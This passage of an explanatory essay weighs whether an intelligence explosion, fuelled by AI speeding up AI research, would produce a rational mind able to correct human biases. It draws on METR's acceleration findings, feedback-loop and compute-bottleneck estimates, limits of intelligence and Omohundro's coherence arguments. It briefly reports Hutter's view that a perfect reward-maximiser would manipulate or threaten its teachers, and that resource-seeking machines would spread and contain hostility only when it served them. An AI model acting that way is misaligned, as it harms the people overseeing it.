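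A much larger investigation suggests that AI is still speeding up research. Anthropic gave the research organisation METR access to internal information for the investigation, which METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration.

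METR reported the speed-up in scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates a model's overall ability with a single number. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Its report therefore supports the claim that progress has sped up more strongly than the claim that AI caused the speedup.

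Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. She calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. At the upper end of her range, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute (the computing power used to train it) and on the quality of its algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, because ½ + (3 × ½) = 2.
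2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the labour must increase ninefold to triple the discoveries, because 3 is the square root of 9.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra roughly estimates that each researcher now gets about ten times as much done. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. The agreement is not strong confirmation, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes an earlier Anthropic report partly because such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

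### Estimating the strength of the loop

A doubled pace is not an explosion. Premise 2 requires progress to keep accelerating because of the machines' own contribution, and not because companies keep buying chips and hiring people. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

strength = return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

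The strength works like Yudkowsky's *k*: above 1 the acceleration sustains itself, and below 1 it fizzles out.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both been roughly tripling each year. They set the effect of better algorithms at 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

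Nobody has measured that last effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, well below the 15% needed. The strength of the loop would be 6.5 × ln(4) ÷ 16, or 0.56.

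Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers gave a range of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that research speeds up less than people's work does, because research needs more than labour. The table applies their formula to different assumptions, always over the same 16 points.

| AI makes researchers | Strength if research needs only labour | Strength if labour and computing power matter equally |
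|---|---|---|
| 2 times as productive | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 4 times as productive | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 12 times as productive | 1.01 | 0.50 |

The bottom row gives a higher strength than the evidence supports, because the staff who report a twelvefold gain are using newer models that presumably score higher, so the gain should be spread over more than 16 points. But other assumptions could raise the strength. The rate of algorithmic progress is disputed, and one estimate from Epoch AI is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. If research inputs still only tripled, every figure in the table would roughly double, and the central estimate would rise from 0.56 to about 1.2, which would reverse the conclusion.

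Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. For instance, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a calculation that spreads the gains evenly over many models may understate the most recent gains.

On this model, METR's finding does not settle the matter either. Suppose the loop's strength is 0.5 and chips and staff keep growing at a steady rate. Each improvement then leads to another half as large, as in Chalmers's shrinking series, and the total is twice the first improvement. Progress would eventually become twice as fast and stay that way. Cotra takes the doubling as a sign that the gains may compound, and calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The two possibilities look much the same at first. If the pace is still close to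 double in late 2027, the loop is probably weak. If it has doubled again without a matching rise in spending, Cotra's extrapolation will be much more plausible.

### Three views of the same evidence

In September 2026, GovAI published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by a group including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but companies could run enough copies of an automated researcher to equal millions more. These copies would help build better successors, and years of progress might fit into months. The group thinks preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. But they consider an explosion far from certain,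 as Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at between 0.1 and 0.2 of the level needed. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a result in this range if AI has made researchers only twice as productive and computing power matters as much as labour, so someone can accept their model and still reach Naam's conclusion.

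Some of the disagreement comes from asking about different times. Naam and Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop as it is now, with people doing part of the work. Hinton and his co-authors are mainly concerned with what would happen once AI could do all of it. The difference matters because, under Amdahl's law, research would be ten times as fast if 90% of the work were done instantly, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. A loop that is weak today might therefore strengthen suddenly, or it might stay weak for years because the last tasks are the hardest to automate.

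*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, and separates two kinds of progress. More efficient AI does more work on the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI takes over tasks that only people could do before. A company with a million tireless programmers but no way to automate the choice of projects would have plenty of efficiency and too little capability.

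They also disagree about which tests to trust. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete coding tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. OpenAI's figure for real research tasks at the same success rate was 15 minutes. Naam concludes that benchmarks make full automation look much closer than it is. He acknowledges that the tasks and models differed, but the gap is large enough to justify some caution about forecasts that rely on benchmarks.

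The deepest disagreement is about diminishing returns. Hinton and his co-authors think a large enough automated workforce might overcome them. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough. The growth equation described earlier allows either outcome, and neither side has the data to determine its exponents.

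Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at AI companies. The staff may have seen evidence that academics have not. People who expect an intelligence explosion may also be more likely to join AI companies.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

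An automated researcher might think of an idea in seconds, but testing it could mean training a model on thousands of chips. Suppose a company can afford 100 large experiments a year, and ten of them lead to improvements. Better researchers might choose experiments so well that 50 succeed, which would make progress five times as fast. But they couldn't have more than 100 successes a year without more chips or cheaper experiments.

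Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another, in this case researchers and computing power. If it is above 1, adding researchers can keep making up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the shortage limits how far research effort can rise. The table shows how much research effort rises if the number of researchers grows while computing power stays fixed, assuming the two start with equal weight.

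| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. On this reasoning, they got an elasticity of 2.58.

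But the most advanced AI models also grew much larger, so an experiment at close to full scale needed far more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model, which counts how many such experiments a company can run. Each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies had not shifted their spending towards researchers. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

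With a fixed supply of chips, an intelligence explosion could happen at the higher elasticity if AI labour improved faster than ideas became harder to find. At the lower elasticity, it could happen only if existing ideas made new ones so much easier to find that human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

It is hard to say which estimate is better. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that computing power for research was always a third of that used for training. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs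 only 10%. The wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong. In their paper with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu call the findings inconclusive.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a company could get around the shortage by using better algorithms to do more with the chips it has, since these have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Whitfill and Wu's second model suggests a possible objection. If an improvement makes the experiments and the final model more efficient by the same proportion, the company can run no more experiments at the level of its most advanced model than before, because that level has risen just as fast. Forethought's argument is therefore strongest where researchers can learn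 what they need from small experiments.

Some algorithms also help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms need ever larger training runs to be useful, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon stop making much progress. However, companies may have found such algorithms because they were buying more chips every year and had little reason to look for others. Automated researchers who were short of chips would look for algorithms that help at smaller scale.

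More money could also ease the shortage. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. Its condition for explosive growth combines this loop with the technological one, so the two together might produce an explosion even if neither is strong enough alone. But the economic loop would probably be slower than the technological one, because chip factories and power stations take time to build.

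The most recent evidence comes from METR's investigation, which, according to thezvi, found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The world's supply of AI chips has also been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and nobody has yet seen what automated researchers would achieve without that growth.

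### Research output and sound judgement

Even a strong loop might improve only a fairly small set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop can continue if only the narrow ones improve. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, because AI learns best where a computer can quickly check the answer. A computer can quickly test whether a program runs faster, but it is much harder to check whether a government has chosen the right policy on digital beings.

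The automation figures have the same limitation. Anthropic's index classifies tasks by how much of each one Claude does, and OpenAI's figures record whether its models finish them. Anthropic also reports that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions in August, but the agents could have acted on mistaken beliefs without triggering it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes closest to testing judgement. It compares Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from about 50% for the models of 2025. The improvement matters because deciding what to do next in a research project takes more judgement than writing code.

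But a system could be very good at these decisions and still be overconfident about its results, or keep defending a conclusion after the evidence contradicted it. Many successful scientists have done both. To find out whether AI systems do the same, researchers have to test them for bias directly, with problems like those that Tversky and Kahneman gave their students.

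## Limits on what any mind can know, compute or bring about

Premise 3 of the cure argument is that machines would improve far enough to produce a mind capable of correcting human irrationality. Even a strong feedback loop does not guarantee this, because the loop has to stop somewhere and might stop too early. Some human problems might also remain however much machines improve, because poor reasoning does not cause them.

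### Where an explosion might stop

Ord lists six ceilings that an intelligence explosion could reach:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could lose an unfair game. A perfect chess player with only a king will lose to any competent beginner who has a king and a queen.
- *Resources.* The solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy. A mind that needed the energy of many stars would have to wait a very long time to get it.
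- *Hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the best computer that physics allows.
- *Algorithms.* The best possible neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, may be much less intelligent than some other program running on the same computer.
- *Training data.* People have never put much of what they know into words, so a very intelligent machine might have no way to learn certain skills.
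- *An early stall.* Some limitation of the first AI in the series might halt the process before it reaches any other ceiling.

Ord points out that writers sometimes tacitly assume an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting machine as omniscient or perfectly rational. If an explosion can stop below those limits, two explosions might end at different levels, and neither would have to produce a perfectly rational machine.

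The argument that an intelligence explosion would cure human irrationality does not depend on machines reaching the physical limits of computation. For example, a pocket calculator can do the few steps of arithmetic needed to work out how likely someone with a positive breast-screening result is to have cancer. Hardware and energy are therefore unlikely to be the obstacle.

A lack of training data could be a more serious limit. To help the accountant who won't sell her shares, a machine would have to know what leads a person to admit that she has been making excuses, and few people write honest accounts of that. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the paper by Hinton, Bengio and others, accepts that data could hold back progress, but much more in some fields than in others. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that AI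 has already absorbed most human knowledge and that getting useful new data requires both calculation and interaction with the world, guided by experience and values.

Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would solve this problem with current methods, because performance may level off wherever a computer can't check the answers.

Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that people commonly infer that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research was automated, and that the industry has narrowed its efforts to coding and AI research. That inference is doubtful if excellent results on one type of task don't guarantee broad ability, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues. An explosion might stall after producing a machine that is superhuman at programming but mediocre at noticing when people deceive themselves.

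### The most intelligent agent possible

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has worked out in detail what the highest ceiling would look like. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and Shane Legg had earlier turned this definition into a score between 0 and 1. In simplified form:

intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−*K*) × the reward the agent can expect there

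Here *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, so one with a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of one with a 13-bit program.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future. If AIXI has observed 2, 4 and 8, it assigns a high probability to 16 coming next, because "keep doubling" is a short program. It also gives a little weight to "double twice, then print sevens", which is longer but fits the same numbers.

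Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing an answer. Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no general method can identify all such programs in advance. A real machine could only approach AIXI's score.

Hutter uses games to illustrate the idea of an upper bound. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and a computer a million times as fast would only make the same moves sooner. Chess also has a perfect strategy, following every line of play to the end, but it takes so much calculation that real programs can keep improving without ever reaching it. Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

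A maximum intelligence score of 1 would still leave plenty of room for an intelligence explosion if humans score 0.001, but if they score 0.9, machines could never be incomprehensibly more intelligent than people. Hutter doubted that humans are near the maximum but could not exclude it, partly because behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible given the person's actual goals. He also noted that a tiny advantage might decide a contest between nearly perfect agents, as a fraction of a second decides a race.

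Perfect rationality also guarantees little about how an agent will behave. Hutter thought that AIXI, though perfectly rational, would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers if it could get more reward that way.

### Calculations that take too long

AIXI is an extreme case, but ordinary reasoning can also be too hard to do exactly. The rule for updating odds is easy to apply to one disease and one test. But if a doctor has to consider 100 conditions, each of which may be present or absent and may affect the others, there are 2^100 possible combinations, or about 10^30. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. A computer a thousand times as fast would need only 40 years, but adding ten more conditions would bring the time back to about 40,000 years.

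There are often shortcuts. For example, if each condition in a chain affects only the next one, a computer can find the exact probabilities almost instantly. But computer scientists have proved that exact probabilistic inference is "NP-hard" in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most experts doubt that one exists. In the worst cases, finding an approximate answer that is guaranteed to be close is just as hard.

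Any real mind must therefore use shortcuts, as people do. A shortcut that fails in the same way every time produces a bias, so a superintelligence would probably have some biases, although they might be much rarer than ours and occur in different situations.

This limit may not matter much in practice. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that programs already play very strong chess using approximate methods, with a tiny fraction of the computation that perfect play would need. It also warns that the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find it and run it. If so, neither enthusiasts nor sceptics can calculate in advance how close a superintelligence would come to ideal reasoning.

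### Forecasts that run out

Better reasoning also can't make up for imprecise measurements when the system is chaotic, meaning that small errors grow rapidly. Suppose that the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. After 20 days they have doubled ten times, so they are 1,024 times as large as at the start. To forecast about 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy, meteorologists would need measurements about 1,000 times as precise:

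extra days of forecast = 2 × log₂(improvement in precision)

Measurements a million times as precise would extend weather forecasts by about 40 days, and measurements a billion times as precise by about 60. A superintelligence could design better instruments, but each further 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement in precision. In the real atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, so the gains would probably be smaller.

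Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that no reasoning machine can verify, in every possible case, how far ahead it can predict. This does not prevent a weather service, for example, from learning roughly how far to trust its forecasts by comparing them with the weather that follows.

Another reason people are hard to predict is that they react to predictions. If a navigation app tells drivers that a road will be quiet at eight o'clock, many of them will take it and the road will be full. A smarter app could allow for this reaction, but drivers with equally smart software could anticipate the adjustment.

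A forecaster can be rational despite all of these limits. A meteorologist who can't know whether it will rain in six weeks can still give the chance as 30%. If it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives that figure, her beliefs fit the evidence well. A farmer with a reservoir doesn't need an exact forecast. The limits of prediction are therefore a stronger objection to the idea that a superintelligence would know everything than to the idea that it could correct human biases.

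### Rational choices with bad results

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, are each deciding whether to cut their emissions. Each cut costs the country that makes it £4 billion and improves the climate by an amount worth £3 billion to each country. The table shows each country's gain or loss in billions of pounds, with Northland's first.

| | Southland cuts | Southland does not cut |
|---|---|---|
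| Northland cuts | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Northland does not cut | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Southland cuts its emissions, Northland gains £2 billion by cutting too and £3 billion by not cutting. If Southland doesn't cut, Northland loses £1 billion by cutting and nothing by not cutting. Whatever Southland does, then, Northland is better off not cutting, and Southland can reason in the same way. So neither country cuts and both gain nothing, when each would have gained £2 billion if both had cut.

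Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government is mistaken about the facts or its own interests. If each had a superintelligent adviser that cared only about that country, the advisers would probably confirm the decision.

Better reasoning might help people who underestimate the danger of climate change. But governments, companies and voters also have conflicting interests, and many would rather somebody else paid. Curing everyone's biases would leave those conflicts in place.

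The best reply is that people can change the payoffs. Suppose the two countries sign a treaty that requires any country that fails to cut its emissions to pay £2 billion into an international fund. If Southland cuts, Northland now gains £2 billion by cutting but only £1 billion by not cutting. If Southland does not cut, Northland loses £1 billion by cutting and £2 billion by not cutting. Cutting is now the better choice in both cases, and neither country had to become more generous. A superintelligence might be very good at designing such treaties and detecting who was cheating.

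Repeated dealings can have a similar effect. If two countries each cut their emissions every year until the other fails to, a country that cheats gains an extra £1 billion once and then loses £2 billion every year afterwards. Machines might have a further advantage. If two of them run the same program and both know it, each can expect the other to make the same choice, and some decision theorists argue that cooperating is then the rational choice.

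Treaties still need someone to enforce them. Hutter considered a world in which constructive collaboration replaced economic competition, and thought it could last only if violators were dealt with quickly and effectively. This might require a powerful world government, the loss of individual privacy and severe limits on freedom, which many people would reject for good reasons.

A country may also be right to think that a treaty would make it worse off. Suppose cutting emissions costs each country £4 billion, and each country's cut is worth £5 billion to Northland, which floods easily, but only £1 billion to Southland. Northland will cut its emissions even without a treaty, and each country then gains £1 billion. If Southland cut too, Northland would gain £6 billion and Southland would lose £2 billion, so Southland has no reason to sign. Northland could solve this by paying Southland £4 billion,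 which would leave each country with a gain of £2 billion instead of £1 billion. A clever negotiator can find such deals when there is a surplus to share, but there may be no deal to find when two countries each want sole control of the same holy city.

Hutter also expected competition to continue among superintelligent machines. He reasoned that machines that aimed to acquire resources would tend to acquire more of them and spread until they made up most of the population. They would limit their hostility only where that served their interests, much as countries have often replaced war with trade because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides.

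These conflicts show that a world without irrationality could still have wars, pollution and poverty. They are consistent with premise 3, because the premise is about irrationality and the countries in the example are rational.

### Whether more intelligence is worth much

In 2026 several writers also questioned whether intelligence well above the human level would have much practical value. Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, was struck by how little daily life had changed even though an AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical claim open for 87 years. Employment was fairly steady, and productivity growth was decent but not exceptional. One explanation, which Smith attributes to the writer Ruxandra Teslo, is that governance and other frictions prevent people from making full use of AI. A more radical explanation is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

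In March, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence measures how efficiently a mind converts information into skill, and that this efficiency has an upper limit. He compared raising it to "making the ball rounder", because a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. He accepted that clever people are not quite at the limit, and that machines would have more speed and memory. But he thought people could get most of those benefits from external tools, such as notebooks and computers.

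Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, base a similar view on irreducible error, the forecasting error that nobody can eliminate because outcomes are partly random. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time. The best strategy is to call heads on every toss, which is right 70% of the time. If people already manage 68%, a superintelligence can gain only two percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of life is more like this coin than like chess. They predict that AI will not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially those working in teams.

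The investor Clifford Sosin emphasizes missing facts instead of randomness. He argues that reasoning fills the gaps between facts people already have. According to *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, a summary of his essay, this works well in law, coding and mathematics, where the rules are consistent, but in biology or economics people have to test their ideas. Hutter had similarly argued that a mind that thinks faster while the world stays the same has more time to consider each observation, but there may be a limit to what it can learn from the same observations.

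Critics reply that there is no particular reason for the limit to be near the human level. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) calls it anthropocentric to expect the limit there. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but rejects most of the rest of his argument. People also differ greatly in ability, though their brains are all about the same size and use about 20 watts, so it would be odd if the best of them had nearly reached a limit on every possible mind.

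Small improvements can also be very valuable when there are many chances to use them. Someone who makes 10,000 even-money bets of £1, with a 50% chance of winning each, can expect to break even. With a 52% chance, they can expect to make £400 and are very unlikely to lose money overall. Smith adds that companies can make as many copies of a machine as they can afford to run, whereas the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate. Even if each machine were only as clever as a good engineer, a million of them could do a great deal of work.

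Drug development might help show whether Teslo's explanation or Sosin's is closer to the truth. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If friction is the main problem, better AI should choose better candidates, so more of them should succeed even if trials take as long as before. If the problem is that nobody can work out from known facts how a drug will affect a whole human body, the success rate should rise very little until researchers have gathered much more data. Mathematics can't settle the question, because neither regulation nor missing facts limit it much.

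Even if the sceptics are right about elections and drugs, premise 3 could still be true, because many human errors are far larger than irreducible error. The physicians who misjudged the breast-screening result had all the facts they needed. A statistics student could correct their mistake, so a machine would not have to surpass the best human thinkers to do so.

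## Does greater intelligence bring greater rationality?

A machine that could correct the physicians' mistake might still make serious mistakes of its own. Premise 4 of the cure argument is that the mind produced by an intelligence explosion would be rational. In theory, a machine that could rewrite itself would have good reason to remove its faults. But in people and existing AI systems, greater intelligence seems to reduce some biases and leave others almost unchanged.

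### Why a machine might remove its own faults

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the best-known case for premise 4. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems of almost any design would try to clarify their goals and pursue them rationally. He explained the reasoning in a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). It goes roughly like this:

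1. A system with a goal chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. One such action is to change its own software. A better way of learning helps with everything the system does afterwards, so changes of this kind are unusually valuable.
3. An inconsistency in the system's preferences or beliefs can cost it resources and give it nothing in return.
4. The system therefore has a reason to find its inconsistencies and remove them.

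The standard illustration of step 3 is a money pump. Suppose an agent owns painting A. It prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $1 to swap a painting for one it prefers. A dealer trades it B for A and $1, then C for B and $1, then A for C and $1. The agent now has the painting it started with and is $3 poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so the dealer can start again.

Omohundro gives the example of someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. Even with no dealer involved, he could spend his life driving between the three cities without ever improving his situation.

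Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. He should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Omohundro pointed out that markets and evolution already punish irrational behaviour, but only where a competitor is exploiting it. A machine that could inspect its own design would also look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) called irrationalities "opportunities for self-improvement" and rational systems "a kind of attracting surface". On this view, machines might start out irrational in many different ways, but improving themselves would bring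 them all closer to the same standard.

He did not expect machines to become perfectly rational. In the talk he said that a machine would remove its irrationalities if doing so did not take too many resources, and in 2013 he wrote that a sufficiently powerful system should come close to the best behaviour possible with its resources. This standard is much the same as resource rationality, which Lieder and Griffiths apply to people.

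One weakness of this argument is that an agent may have a reason to change and still not do it. Omohundro compared self-improvement to a force of nature and noted that people were spending $8 billion a year on it. The online essay *AI prediction case study 5* replies that some people don't want to improve themselves, and that this should count as evidence against him. It adds that a theorem that inconsistent agents lose money does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become consistent.

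A machine would also have to recognize its faults using the judgement it already has. The accountant who won't sell her losing shares has plenty of reason to examine her thinking, but when she does, her excuses seem sound because she checks them with the same reasoning that produced them. A machine with a similar fault might inspect itself thoroughly and approve what it found. It would have some advantage over her because it could test copies of itself on problems with known answers, but many important questions have no known answers.

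### What the theorems prove

Omohundro's ideal is an agent that maximizes expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a bet that wins £10 if a fair coin lands heads and loses £4 if it lands tails is worth (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 4) = £3 on average. The calculation for expected utility is the same, but with utilities instead of pounds.

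*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out four conditions on an agent's preferences. An agent whose preferences meet all four provably behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility.

- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. The owner of the paintings breaks this condition.
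- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough, but keep B when C is likely enough.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

To show that a competent machine would maximize expected utility, one would have to show that breaking any of these conditions exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss. Bales reports that nobody has done this for continuity. An agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be strange, but the agent lowers its risk of disaster each time it pays.

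The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that completeness has a similar problem. Suppose a woman has two job offers, one in Lisbon near her sister and a better-paid one in Oslo, and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, an extra £100 a year from the Lisbon firm would make her prefer that job. But she still prefers neither, so her preferences have a gap, which completeness rules out.

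Because of this gap, she might give up the improved Lisbon offer for Oslo, and then Oslo for the original Lisbon offer, which would leave her £100 a year worse off for no reason. She can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. This rule never requires her to act against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the original Lisbon offer to Oslo. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid guaranteed losses. Several of the commonly cited theorems are not about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Another theorem links avoiding losses to maximizing expected utility, but it assumes completeness.

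One answer is that a capable agent would fill the gaps in its preferences itself. The online essay *Why Not Subagents?* treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of smaller agents, each with complete preferences. Suppose one part of the woman wants to be near her sister, another wants the money, and either can veto a change. She holds the original Lisbon offer, and a recruiter will let her swap it for Oslo and later swap Oslo for the improved Lisbon offer. The part that wants to be near her sister vetoes the first swap, so she misses out on an extra £100 a year that both parts wanted. The parts would do better to agree in advance on how to settle such cases, and such an agreement would tend to fill the gaps in her preferences.

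Thornley objected in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the essay considers only one way of making decisions, in which a single part can block any exchange it dislikes. If the woman looks ahead, she can accept Oslo as a step towards the better Lisbon offer without changing her preferences.

Thornley seems to have the stronger argument, but it does little to weaken premise 4. The woman with the job offers has made no mistake, and a machine would not be irrational merely because it could not rank a cathedral against a forest. Premise 4 requires a machine that does not make serious errors, and a machine with incomplete preferences could meet that requirement.

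A more serious problem is that consistency is only part of rationality. Someone who is certain that the moon landings were faked may have consistent beliefs, because he also believes that every photograph and rock sample is a forgery. Nobody could sell him a set of bets that was bound to lose whatever the truth was, though he would lose any bet that the landings were faked. Dutch books therefore give a machine a reason to make its beliefs agree with each other, but not to make them agree with the evidence, which is much harder.

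Omohundro could reply that false beliefs also waste resources, so a machine would try to correct them. This is true of a false belief about the strength of a bridge, but it is less clear for beliefs the machine never has to act on, or whose consequences arrive decades later.

Bales raises the related difficulty that we can describe any behaviour as maximizing some utility. The accountant maximizes hers if we suppose she cares more about avoiding the feeling of loss than about money. So the prediction that a superintelligence will maximize expected utility rules out almost no behaviour until someone specifies what the superintelligence wants.

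### Whether competition would make machines consistent

A machine might become more rational without examining itself, if developers and customers kept the competent systems and discarded the rest. Bales agrees that this pressure would have some effect but doubts that it would remove every inconsistency, because successful organisations often have preferences that go round in circles. Suppose three directors vote on where to open an office:

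| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Cardiff | Leeds | Bristol |
| Bob | Leeds | Bristol | Cardiff |
| Carol | Bristol | Cardiff | Leeds |

On a board of three directors, Alice and Bob prefer Leeds to Bristol, Bob and Carol prefer Bristol to Cardiff, and Carol and Alice prefer Cardiff to Leeds. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board's majority preferences are circular, like those of the owner of the paintings. Companies in very competitive industries still use majority votes, presumably because the inconsistency rarely costs them much or because voting has other benefits.

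Inconsistent preferences rarely cost an agent much because a money pump is hard to operate. The operator has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and be able to supply the goods. A swindler usually has easier methods, such as lying, which also work on agents whose preferences are consistent.

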